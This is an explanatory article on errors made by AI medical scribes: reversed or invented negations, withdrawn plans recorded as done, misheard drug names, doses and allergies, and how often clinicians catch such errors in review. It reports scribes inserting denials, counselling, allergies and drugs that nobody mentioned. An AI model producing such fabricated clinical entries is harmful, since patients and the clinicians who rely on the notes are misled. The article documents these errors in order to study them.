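Negative questions are harder still. If the doctor asks "You're not getting dizzy any more?" and the patient says "Yeah", she may mean that the dizziness has stopped or that she still has it. A listener in the room can usually tell from her tone, but a transcript doesn't preserve tone, so either "Dizziness resolved" or "Ongoing dizziness" in the note would be a guess.

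Kuhn warns that a clinician's question can become the patient's statement. This matters most for short questions such as "No chest pain?" If the transcript attributes those words to the patient and drops the question mark, they become a denial, even though the patient may have nodded to say that she did have pain.

Other errors come from misjudging which words a "no" applies to. Linguists call the negating word the cue and the words it applies to its scope. A patient says, "No fever, a cough, bit of a sore throat", and the note reads "Denies fever, cough and sore throat". The model has kept the cue but extended its scope to the whole list. It can also make the scope too narrow, turning "I haven't had any fever or chills" into "No fever. Reports chills." Speakers mark these boundaries with pauses and changes of pitch, which the speech recogniser has to convert into punctuation.

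NegEx, a program that Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, searched written records for phrases such as "denies" and treated medical terms within a few words of them as negated. Modern language models don't need such a fixed rule, but resources for testing how well they follow negation in conversation are scarce, according to *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of German survey interviews held through virtual-reality avatars. It also notes that the accuracy of negation detection varies substantially from one collection to another, so a model that does well on tidy hospital letters may do worse with a patient who rambles. Negation is also common in speech. In the *InterView-C* transcripts, 19.8% of sentences contained at least one negation, although those interviews weren't medical.

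A note can mislead even when it gets the scope of the negation right. A patient says "No pain, just tightness", and the note reads "Denies chest pain". The denial is accurate, but the note leaves out the tightness, and angina, the chest discomfort caused by poor blood flow to the heart, often feels like tightness or pressure. A doctor who checked the denial against the transcript would find the words "no pain" and might stop there.

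The summary can also record a symptom the patient denied as present and omit the one she reported. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to rate transcription errors and gave them a made-up practice example. A patient describes her eye as "not painful, just a bit gritty", but the transcript says only that it is painful. The instructions class this as an error with significant clinical impact.

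### Denials nobody gave and words the speaker took back

Suppose a doctor asks about cough and fever, and the patient says no to both. The note reads "Denies cough, fever, breathlessness and chest pain," although the doctor never asked about the last two. Clinicians often list these four symptoms together, so a model that writes by predicting likely text may add the two that weren't discussed. A template with a standard set of negatives can also add them.

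Some doctors may be glad to see the extra items. The clinicians in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* counted pertinent negatives among the things that go unspoken in a consultation and so never reach the note. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is talking comfortably in full sentences and not say so aloud. "Not breathless while talking" records what the doctor saw, but "denies breathlessness" means the patient answered a question. If nobody asked whether she gets breathless on the stairs, only the first statement is true, and only the doctor can honestly add it.

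A retraction causes a different problem, because the software has to let a later statement cancel an earlier one. In one consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb and wrist still, but then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One of the resulting notes recorded "Thumb spica applied".

Fox and colleagues consider this a case of software treating a withdrawn statement as the final decision, not a negation error, and they found no category for it in published lists of scribe errors. The distinction is reasonable, since a model could process "not" correctly and still fail to delete the splint. The lost correction to the amlodipine dose in the invented visit is the same kind of error, and it involves no negating word. Sometimes the error is visible in the note itself, because the plan section contains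 the brace that the patient actually received.

### Why overall accuracy hides a lost "no"

The standard measure of a speech recogniser is its word error rate. To calculate it, researchers compare the recogniser's transcript with a correct one and count the words it replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcript (N):

Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

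If the speech recogniser drops one "no" from a 1,500-word consultation and gets everything else right, the word error rate is 1/1,500, or about 0.07%. Dropping one "the" would give the same rate. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99.93% accuracy for a transcript that reverses the most important finding of the visit.

Researchers often remove non-lexical sounds such as "um" before scoring transcripts for errors, because these sounds rarely matter. When Ellis and colleagues did this, 20 of their 298 pairs of correct and machine-transcribed utterances became perfect matches. If the filter also removes an "uh-uh" that answered a question, the score won't count the missing answer as an error.

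*Beyond WER* (2026), a test of scribes in noisy conditions, adds a negation error rate, which is the share of consultations in which the transcript gets the negation of at least one clinically relevant item wrong, such as "fever" for "no fever". Across 100 consultations of 1,500 words, losing one such "no" in each and making no other mistakes would give a word error rate of 0.07% but a negation error rate of 100%. *InterView-C* uses a simpler measure, the share of negating words that the recogniser reproduces.

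Both measures are improvements, but they check only the transcript. Neither would detect the error in the note that recorded "No chest pain" when the answer to "Has the chest pain gone?" was "No", because every word of that transcript was correct. The negation error rate also counts a consultation with one reversed finding the same as one with six.

Ellis and colleagues tested how well existing measures track clinical importance. They used 298 patient utterances that a speech recogniser got at least partly wrong, some from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock GP consultations. Two eye doctors judged whether someone reading only the transcript would misunderstand the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant. The doctors initially agreed on 79% of the utterances and settled the rest by discussion.

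Word error rate was poor at separating dangerous errors from harmless ones. Measures that use language models to compare meaning did somewhat better but were still unreliable. One likely reason is that "some mild pain" and "no mild pain" share a subject and most of their words, so software that scores similarity can rate them as close.

A language model with tuned instructions matched the doctors' final ratings on 45 of 50 test cases. The model could help a hospital compare speech recognisers, but it wouldn't catch errors in individual notes, because it needs a correct transcript to compare against, which a clinic doesn't have. Several of the researchers work for Ufonia, the company whose automated system made the cataract calls.

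Some lost negations are minor. In another of the practice examples, a patient who smokes occasionally says he doesn't vape, and the transcript suggests that he does. The instructions rate this error as minimal because a reader would still know that he smokes.

Older research on dictation illustrates how little a buyer can learn from an overall error rate. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* examined 217 notes and found an error rate of 7.4% in the software's drafts, with 5.7% of those errors clinically significant. If the drafts had contained only the significant errors, their error rate would have been about 0.4%. Professional transcriptionists also brought the rate down to 0.4% by editing the drafts, but only 8.9% of the remaining errors were significant. The hypothetical drafts would therefore contain about 11 times as many significant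 errors as the edited notes, at the same overall rate.

### What the audit found, and what its counts mean

One of the audit's eleven targeted searches looked for polarity errors in the notes and found 167 candidates. The reviewing panel upheld 24 of them (14.4%), a higher share than for most kinds of error. Because denials are easy to check, the panel's strictness probably affected them less than it affected omissions.

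Four of the groups into which software later sorted the findings bear on negation.

| Group | Findings | Consultations | Findings rated highly important | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling or redness recorded as denied when present | 16 | 4 | 7 | B, C |
| Invented counselling and unasked negatives | 20 | 8 | 4 | B, C |
| Withdrawn splint recorded as applied | 11 | 1 | 5 | A, B |
| Urgent warning signs reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | 4 | 7 | A, B, C |

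In one case from the first group, a patient reported inflamed knees and the clinician found swelling and redness on examination. The patient was recorded in the note as denying both. Scribes B and C worked from audio, so either the recogniser or the language model could have caused the errors in this group.

The 20 in the second row includes both unasked negatives and advice that the clinician never gave. The 11 splint findings amount to about two separate errors. The audit's labelling model classified the last group as negation errors, but the example from that group contains no reversed "no". In that example, a clinician named sudden weight gain as a reason to make urgent contact, and the note linked it to booking a routine appointment instead.

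Negation is not the most common error. The 24 upheld negation findings are under 4% of the audit's 618, while the searches for fabrications and omissions produced 97 and 78. The groups in the table draw on every search, so adding them to the 24 would count some findings twice.

The true number of negation errors is probably higher than 24, however, because reviewers record many of them under other categories. If the recogniser drops "uh-uh" and the note doesn't mention chest pain, a reviewer will record an omission. If the note says the patient denied a symptom that nobody asked about, the reviewer will record a fabrication. If the patient says "No pain, just tightness" and the note leaves out the tightness, the reviewer may record an omission or no error at all. Half of the notes also came from Scribe A and involved no speech recognition, so negation errors could easily be more common in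 a noisy clinic with soft-spoken patients.

Negation errors were also less predictable than most. They were one of only two broad types of error that never affected two products in the same consultation, although they did appear in more than one product. With so few cases this could be chance, but the pattern does little to help a doctor guess which conversations are risky.

### Why a false denial reads as normal

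Most clinical notes contain several denials, and most of those denials are true. A doctor who has reviewed many drafts that day has already read "denies chest pain" many times, and a false denial is worded the same way as a true one.

A false negation also usually fits the rest of the note. If a draft wrongly says "reports chest pain" and the plan is to continue the same tablets and return in six months, the doctor should notice the mismatch. A false "denies chest pain" is consistent with that plan. She might notice a contradiction if another section contains the correct information, as the examination could have for the inflamed knees, but a symptom such as breathlessness may not be mentioned anywhere else.

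The next reader is also less likely to question a false denial than an omission. If the note doesn't mention breathlessness, a careful colleague may wonder whether anyone asked, and ask again. If it says "denies breathlessness", he reads that someone did ask and that the answer was no. Swelling and redness in a knee can be signs of an infected joint, so a doctor who takes a follow-up call and reads that the patient denied both has less reason to bring her in that day. A false denial of an allergy likewise makes the next reader less likely to ask about it.

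Suppose the woman in the invented visit comes back a month later about her swollen ankles and sees a different doctor. He would think of heart failure if she were also breathless, but the signed note records that she denies breathlessness and can lie flat. Since she takes amlodipine, the swelling looks like a side effect, so he changes the tablet and books a routine review. If she mentions the stairs, the note makes her breathlessness look less than a month old, and he may start by looking for something sudden, such as a chest infection.

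## Why medication and allergy details go wrong

At that return visit, the second doctor relies on the note's drug list as much as on its denials. Unlike a denial, which is either right or wrong, the medication information has several parts, and a mistake in any of them can lead to the wrong treatment. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, the sorting software labelled the allergy and medication group as omissions, but 20 of the group's 111 findings came from the search for fabrications, so the scribes were adding drug and allergy facts as well as leaving them out.

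### Rare names and names that sound alike

Most drug names are rare in ordinary speech, so a speech recogniser can replace them with a common phrase that sounds similar. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes two such errors at a Dutch clinic. Pantoprazole became *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and the heart drug nebivolol became a line meaning "patient reports no fun". A doctor could read the second error as a remark about low mood and might not notice that a drug was missing.

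*MedAstra* (2026) tests ways of recovering misheard medical terms. On one of its test sets, ordinary speech recognition got 71.6% of the medical terms right but found only 58.9% of the rare ones.

Overall accuracy figures hide this problem, just as they hide a lost "no". In *MedWER*, Behling (2026) found that drugs, diagnoses and symptoms made up 2.7% of the words in the 57 UK recordings that Fox and colleagues also used. A recogniser could get all of those terms wrong and still be 97.3% accurate. The general-purpose recognisers that Behling tested did somewhat worse on medical terms than on words overall. One got 19.1% of all words in those consultations wrong and 23.4% of the medical terms. These were small, free models, so commercial products may do much better.

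Patients also mispronounce drug names or half-remember them. *Polaris* (2024), a company paper, describes software that talks to patients and asks them to clarify unfamiliar names. An AI scribe only listens, so it has only the garbled name unless the doctor asks.

People mishear drug names too. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2006) describes a nurse who heard the dose correctly but misheard clonidine, which lowers blood pressure, as Klonopin, which treats seizures and panic attacks. Pharmacy Times' *Look-alike, Soundalike Drugs* (2026) attributes between 6.2% and 14.7% of all medication errors to drugs with similar names or packaging.

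Reports conflict on whether AI scribes record the wrong drug. According to HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, 12 of 20 scribes that Supply Ontario and its partners evaluated recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, heard of scribes confusing similar drug names. Yet *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the Canadian comparison of six products, observed no errors in names or numbers. The Ontario figure counts products that made the mistake, so it doesn't show how often they recorded the wrong drug. A test that used common drugs and clear speakers could miss the problem.

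### Why a language model fills in a plausible drug

When a transcript contains a garbled drug name, the language model still has to write something, and the most likely text in a medication list is the name of a real drug that suits the patient's illness.

*Searching for Best Practices in Medical Transcription with Large Language Model* (2024) shows this step on its own. A speech recogniser had produced "Xeralta has been resumed and patient is back on amino 2", and the researchers asked a language model to replace doubtful words with the most likely ones for cardiology. The model wrote Xarelto, a blood thinner, and amiodarone, which controls heart rhythm. Both guesses are sensible, but amlodipine also begins with a similar sound and is common in cardiology, and the "2" has disappeared. A doctor who saw only the corrected sentence would have no reason to suspect that the model had chosen between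 two drugs.

Correcting transcripts with a language model often helps. In *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025), a model fixed about two-thirds of the transcript errors that were only a few letters off. On one set of recordings, however, the corrected transcripts contained 12 more wrongly inserted medication terms than the originals. In *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a study of transcripts from Korean-English medical lectures, processing added ibuprofen to a discussion of drugs that damage hearing, although the lecturer hadn't mentioned it.

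Software can make better guesses if it also considers how a word sounds. *MedSpeak* (2026) uses a medical reference that links terms by sound as well as meaning. In *MedAstra*'s test, this method raised accuracy on medical terms from 71.6% to 82.4%. *MedAstra*'s own method reached 89.6% but still missed about 18% of the rare terms.

One substitution in the audit fits this explanation well. A clinician prescribed Cetraben, a moisturising cream for dry skin, but Scribe C recorded cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. Both names begin with "cet", cetirizine is much better known internationally, and doctors use both for itchy skin. The error changed the route as well as the drug.

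Another error is harder to explain. A patient said she took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, and Scribe C listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Ibuprofen is the more familiar drug and the more obvious treatment for cramps, so a model choosing the most likely drug should have got it right. Scribe C worked from audio, and it's unclear from the audit whether the speech recogniser or the language model made the error. Doctors therefore can't assume that a wrong drug in a note will be a plausible one.

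Noise can add a drug to a transcript even when there was no drug name to mishear. In the noise test from *Beyond WER*, one patient described an ache in his ankle, and the noisy version of the transcript added "I take Metformin", which he never said. The researchers also tested a safeguard that deletes important claims unless the software can support them with an exact quotation from the transcript. The metformin claim would probably survive, because the transcript contains those words.

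*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that scribes should keep the recogniser's confidence scores and flag doubtful words for the reviewer. A flagged gap where the drug name should be would be much safer than a fluent guess. But the recogniser may give a high score to "plant care", which consists of common words, so a drug list with no flags could still be wrong.

### Doses, units and frequency

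"Fifteen" and "fifty" start with the same syllable and differ mainly in stress and a final "n". The Pennsylvania report describes a patient who received 50 mg of Toradol, a strong painkiller, when the prescriber had ordered 15 mg.

The dose also often has to be calculated. In one consultation in the audit, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol four times a day, and added "that's the full dose". Scribe B wrote "500mg up to four times daily". The drug name, strength and frequency are correct, but the note omits the number of tablets, which halves the maximum daily dose from 4,000 mg to 2,000 mg.

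People can wrongly combine the number of tablets with the strength of each tablet. In another Pennsylvania case, a patient said she took five 30 mg tablets of phenobarbital, a seizure drug, at bedtime, and the doctor wrote 530 mg. A pharmacist questioned the dose, and the doctor changed the order to 150 mg.

Wrong units cause larger errors. A patient may say only "I take a hundred", which leaves the software to supply the unit. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, comes in micrograms, so a note that records 100 micrograms as 100 milligrams overstates the dose a thousandfold, though a pharmacist would almost certainly notice. The software may also get the digits wrong. *Auto Review* (2025), a study of business phone calls, found that an AI model sometimes added a zero to long codes or dropped a few digits. Drug doses are much shorter than those codes, but one extra zero makes a dose ten times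 too high.

Drug-name scores don't measure dose errors well. Behling's list of medical terms excludes standalone numbers because they don't identify a drug. A transcript that changed 15 mg to 50 mg could therefore get a perfect score for medical terms, so a buyer needs a separate test of doses.

Combination tablets contain two drugs, each with its own name and strength. A recogniser can get one drug right and the other wrong, and the result may still be a real product. A common dosing frequency can also replace an unusual one. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. If the patient doesn't state the frequency, the model may fill in "once daily", the most common instruction for tablets.

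Clinicians can prevent some of these errors when they give spoken orders. *Recommendations to Reduce Medication Errors Associated with Verbal Medication Orders and Prescriptions*, from NCC MERP, a US council on medication errors, advises them to say the dose normally and then digit by digit, as in "fifty milligrams... five zero milligrams". It also advises them to confirm the drug by spelling its name, giving both its brand and generic names, or stating what it is for. Stating the purpose is especially useful because, according to the Pennsylvania report, most pairs of drugs with similar-sounding names treat different conditions.

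The same report cites a test of read-back at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. When residents entered 70 spoken orders without reading them back, the error rate was 9.1%. When they read back 75 orders, there were no errors. A true error rate of about 4% could still produce that result in so small a sample, but the checks took only seconds. A doctor who repeats the dose to her patient can also state the drug's name, schedule and purpose, as in "amlodipine, five milligrams, one tablet each morning, for blood pressure", which gives the scribe several clues to which drug she means.

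### Taken, stopped, proposed or prescribed

A note can list the right drug at the right dose and still be wrong about whether the patient takes it. "I was on metformin", "I'm supposed to be on metformin" and "he wants me to try metformin" describe three different situations. A summary that lists only "metformin" under "Medications" makes all three look like current treatment.

In the audit, a clinician offered a patient a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C recorded both as issued prescriptions. Suppose the patient chooses one and develops a rash. The next doctor will read that she was prescribed both and may not know which one caused the rash. To be safe, he may record an allergy to both, which would rule out a drug she has never taken.

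Status errors are hard to notice because every word in the entry may come from the conversation. Finding the drug's name in the transcript won't reveal that the patient stopped taking it in March. The reviewer has to read the surrounding sentences and, if the note records a new prescription, check the order.

### What a camera adds

An audio recording misses medication details that nobody says aloud. For example, a patient can hold up a box and say "this one, every morning" without reading out the name or strength. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that could see the box as well as hear the patient.

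Ten clinical pharmacists worked in pairs, with one playing the patient and the other taking a medication history while wearing camera glasses. They recorded 110 interviews, each covering about three to five medicines. The researchers used ten recordings to refine their instructions to Gemini, Google's AI model, and tested it on the other 100. They scored 2,160 data points against a pharmacist's record of each interview, then repeated the test on the same recordings without the pictures.

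| What the scribe recorded | Correct with video | Correct with audio only |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name, date of birth and allergies | 96% | 91% |
| Drug name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| What the drug was for | 99% | 99% |
| Other clinical notes about the drug | 98% | 99% |
| All data points | 98% | 81% |

The scribe made 46 errors with video (36 wrong entries and 10 omissions) and 410 with audio alone (52 wrong entries and 358 omissions). The 28% for strength and form therefore mostly reflects details that nobody said aloud rather than misheard numbers.

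The camera helped mainly by filling blanks. The fall in wrong entries from 52 to 36 was small enough that it could be due to chance. The remaining errors were harder to notice because more than three-quarters were wrong entries, and a doctor can spot a blank more easily than a wrong strength.

Ten of the 36 wrong entries were for combination products. Five had the wrong name and five had the wrong strength. For example, the scribe recorded dutasteride with tamsulosin as solifenacin with tamsulosin. Both combinations exist and treat urinary symptoms in men, so the error would look reasonable in the patient's medication list. The scribe also misidentified the blood pressure drug lercanidipine three times, recorded a 145 mg strength as 160 mg, and changed a "when required" instruction to one or two tablets at night.

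These results probably overstate how well video would work in practice, because the rooms were quiet, the labels were new, and every interview included medicine packages, which real patients often leave at home. The results may also somewhat understate how well audio can work, because Menz and colleagues refined their instructions on video and didn't adapt them for audio alone. Still, no change to the instructions could recover a medicine's strength from audio if nobody said it aloud.

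The system also saved images of the labels alongside the transcript, and the researchers could resolve all ten omissions by looking at the images. A doctor could check a doubtful drug strength the same way, if the clinic keeps the images and the patient has agreed to the filming.

Apps that read drug names through a camera also make mistakes. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes a phone app that reads handwritten prescriptions in Bangladesh. The app misread "Napa", a paracetamol brand, as morphine. For uncertain readings, it showed a suggestion for the user to confirm. The researcher testing it rejected 18 of 28 suggestions but wrongly accepted dantrolene, a muscle relaxant, for a line that named the painkiller ketorolac. Printed labels are easier to read than handwriting, but a reviewer who sees "dantrolene?" before reading the label could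 make the same mistake.

### What was said, what the patient takes and what was ordered

Suppose the chart in the invented blood pressure visit still lists 10 mg of amlodipine, although the woman has corrected her dose to 5 mg. "What dose is she on?" could then refer to the dose she reported, the dose she takes or the dose her doctors ordered.

What a patient says she takes, what she was prescribed and what she actually takes can differ, and her own clinic's chart may not include a prescription from another practice. For example, another doctor may have prescribed amlodipine 5 mg, and she may say she takes 5 mg while she is still finishing an old box of 10 mg tablets. A note that lists "amlodipine 5 mg" would match the conversation and the latest prescription but not the dose she takes each morning.

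The transcript often doesn't show even what she said, because the speech recogniser may have misheard the number or she may have pointed at the box. The audio might, but the Dutch clinic's system deletes recordings after a week.

An AI scribe with access to the chart can fill in some missing medication details. Cardiologists describe how it can find the chart's entry for furosemide 20 mg once daily when a patient says only "diuretic". This saves the doctor from looking it up, and the entry is usually more reliable than a guess from the audio. But if the patient has halved the dose or stopped taking the drug, the note will make an old prescription look like something she confirmed during the visit.

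When the patient and the chart openly disagree about a dose, the software could keep the chart's dose, replace it with the patient's, or show both. Fox and colleagues gave none of their three products a patient record, so their audit can't show which of these commercial scribes do. Showing both is safest. A note such as "Reports 5 mg since spring; chart lists 10 mg; tablets not checked" would let the doctor see and resolve the discrepancy, which is the purpose of medication reconciliation. If the software silently picks one dose, the drug list no longer shows that there was a discrepancy.

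An order made during the visit needs its own check. If the doctor prescribes 5 mg through the ordering system and the draft note records 10 mg, the pharmacist will still dispense 5 mg, and the error will mislead only people who read the note. But the scribe at the Dutch clinic can also suggest orders, so a misheard dose could appear in both the note and the prescription, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

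### When a note can record "no known allergies"

"No known allergies" is a negation, so it can be wrong in the same ways as other negations, and prescribers and pharmacists act on it. A patient who answers "No, just penicillin" when asked about allergies has reported one, but a model that picks up only the "no" will record that the patient has none.

"No known allergies" can also appear in a note when nobody asked, when somebody asked but the answer was unclear, or when the patient said she had none. Only the last justifies the phrase, and even then only as the patient's report. In the other two cases, the entry should be "not established", as described earlier, ideally with the reason.

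Scribe B recorded the aspirin allergy after an inaudible answer in a chest-pain consultation. Doctors give aspirin early for a suspected heart attack because it reduces clotting, so the invented allergy could have led someone to withhold it. In another consultation in the audit, the patient answered the clinician's question about allergies, but Scribe B's note recorded a prescription with no allergy status.

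The video-enabled scribe made a different mistake when it recorded a prawn allergy as "nil known". The study describes the field as medication allergies, so the model may have left out prawns because they aren't a medicine. The pharmacists still counted this as an error. A reader who sees "nil known" may well assume it covers food. "No known drug allergies" would be clearer if the clinician asked only about drugs.

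Nobody can prove that a patient has no allergies, so "no allergies" in a note means only that none are known. Its reliability depends on who has looked and where. To support the statement, the doctor should ask the patient directly, get a clear answer, and check the allergy list in the chart. If the patient denies an allergy that the chart records, the doctor shouldn't delete the entry on that answer alone. The patient may have forgotten a serious childhood reaction, or the chart may have recorded an upset stomach as an allergy, so the doctor should first find out which drug caused the reaction, what happened, and when.

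Even a correct allergy entry protects the patient only if someone compares it with the new drug. The Pennsylvania report describes a patient with a documented penicillin allergy who received two doses of Zosyn, which contains a penicillin. Neither the doctor nor the nurse realised that the allergy ruled it out, and the pharmacy had closed for the night. The patient was not harmed. A doctor who only checked that the draft's allergy line matched the chart would have found it correct and could still have missed the conflict with the drug prescribed in the plan.

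## What clinicians catch by skimming, from memory and against a source

A doctor can correct a wrong drug or a false denial only if she notices it. People disagree about how often she will, and so about whether a careful read is enough or review also needs fixed checks or outside help. Researchers have studied what clinicians changed in real drafts, and a few have run experiments to see which errors reviewers leave uncorrected.

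### What clinicians change in real drafts

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of their own drafts, recording whether each one left something out, made something up, included something by mistake or showed bias (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They then scored each problem from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

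The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts, fabrications in 11.5% and mistaken inclusions in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they gave at least one error a score of 4 or 5, meaning it could cause serious harm. One of these drafts left out the patient's weight loss, fatigue and change of medication. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts.

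These figures count only the errors that the physicians noticed. To identify omissions, they judged whether the draft lacked anything they would have included in their own note. They worked from memory, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after. Nobody compared the drafts with a recording or transcript, so a physician who had forgotten a symptom would have rated a draft without it as complete.

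In Biro's test of two scribes, residents who had just read the scripts aloud found errors in 70% of drafts, while the Davis physicians had concerns about 32% of theirs. Forgetting could explain part of the gap, but the products, conversations and standards also differed. The Davis physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested, which could have biased the results in either direction.

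The scribe's vendor also measured how much the physicians edited. Of the 960 notes mentioned earlier, 14.9% went unedited. Across all 960, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

If about two-thirds of drafts need no correction, it is reasonable for doctors to leave 14.9% of all drafts unedited. But the vendor's figure counts an unedited draft the same way whether the doctor checked it line by line or signed it unread. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking such figures over time to detect changes in how carefully physicians review. If a department's share of unedited notes rose from 15% to 40% with no change to the product, the department's manager would have good reason to ask why.

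In a study at the University of California, Irvine, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts from two commercial scribes with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences, and coded what each edit changed.

| What the edit touched | Share of the 713 edits |
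|---|---|
| Procedures, tests or laboratory orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |

An edit could count in several rows. Far fewer edits concerned terminology or tone, so the clinicians did much more than polish the prose. One edit changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", giving a usable dose for an epilepsy drug taken twice a day. Others removed irrelevant drugs, clarified whether a patient was still taking a drug, or changed "due to" to "likely due to".

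The 27.3% for medications is the share of clinicians' edits that involved medications, 195 in all. It doesn't show how many drafts had a medication error or how many of those errors the clinicians caught. The researchers sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, had no recordings, and didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. Medication errors that the clinicians overlooked would not have changed the percentage.

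### Why an edit is weak evidence of a check

An edit shows that a clinician read the words she changed, and probably the sentence around them, but little about whether she read the rest of the note. Suppose the doctor in the invented blood pressure visit adds the swollen ankles, deletes the husband's heart attack and signs. Both corrections are sensible, but she may never have looked at the amlodipine dose, which still reads 10 mg. Another doctor might compare every dose with the pharmacy record, find them all correct and change nothing. A measure based on edits would make the first doctor look more careful.

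The edit can also be wrong. The clinician who wrote "Keppra 500 mg" may have read the dose from the chart or the bottle, or remembered it as a common one, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

An experiment led by Biro, who also led the scribe test described earlier, suggests that physicians edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages without fixing the errors in them. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician addressed all four.

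A second summary, epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), reports that 13 to 15 physicians missed each error and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. If those percentages describe the four drafts separately, seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, so at least four others must have edited it without adequately fixing the error.

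Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed that they were safe to use, but this confidence was a poor indicator of how well the physicians had reviewed the drafts.

The two-thirds figure doesn't transfer directly to scribe notes. These physicians were answering messages in a simulation, so they had no consultation to remember. A doctor reviewing a scribe's draft of a telephone consultation would know at once that she hadn't examined the patient. But the simulation may also have made errors easier to catch, because messages are usually much shorter than notes. More than one in five of the drafts contained a planted error, and finding one might have put a physician on guard for the rest.

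### Editing hospital summaries against the record

Researchers at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, tested drafts of a different document, the part of a discharge summary that recounts a patient's stay. For each of 100 admissions, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) obtained one summary from the patient's physicians and one from a language model that worked from the hospital record (*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*).

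Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited the summaries without being told who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. They changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the physicians' summaries. Senior doctors, who also weren't told the origin, then compared the edited versions in pairs.

In 129 of the 200 comparisons, the senior doctors saw no difference between the summaries in fabrications and other inaccuracies. They preferred the version originally written by a physician in 52, mostly by a slight margin, and the AI version in 19. The edited AI summaries scored better for completeness, and the two kinds didn't differ clearly in overall quality.

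Residents changed less of the AI text and left more inaccuracies in it. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but nobody counted the inaccuracies before editing began. If the AI summaries started with more, residents could have caught the same proportion in both kinds of summary and still left more in the AI versions. Small and colleagues list automation bias as one possible cause, alongside the software and the study's design. The models available then couldn't take in the full record, so the software summarised summaries of earlier notes, which often confused the order of events.

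The hospital has since linked each fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from, so a resident who doubts a date no longer has to search several days of records for it.

### One invented splint and six omissions

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, followed a particular fabrication through review at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, then, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. The software had built the drafts from the patients' records and had no recording of a conversation.

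One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed them, and the one who didn't had the least experience. This is encouraging, but with only one error and six physicians, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. The physicians had also written their own notes on the same case earlier in the study, so they were unusually well prepared to notice a treatment that hadn't happened.

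Six drafts contained omissions. Song and colleagues looked for the missing items in the notes that the physicians had written without AI, and found that 21 of those 36 notes left out the same thing. They suggest that the items weren't very important. That may be right, but a doctor who wouldn't have thought to write something down is also unlikely to notice that a draft lacks it. The researchers checked the edited notes for the invented splint but not for the omitted items, so the study gives no detection rate for omissions.

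Three senior physicians, who didn't know which version they were reading, rated the edited notes as more concise than the raw drafts but slightly less correct (4.38 versus 4.45 on a five-point scale) and less complete (4.23 versus 4.34). Those last two differences disappeared when the researchers counted only the first set of ratings for each case, so editing may not have made the notes less accurate. Physicians took a median of 32 seconds to edit a draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note from scratch.

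### Who corrected the dictated notes

Older research on dictation seems to offer much stronger support for human review. O'Kane and colleagues credit review with reducing the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, a 2018 study of 217 notes. A professional transcriptionist worked on each note first, followed by the physician who had dictated it.

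| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser's draft | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

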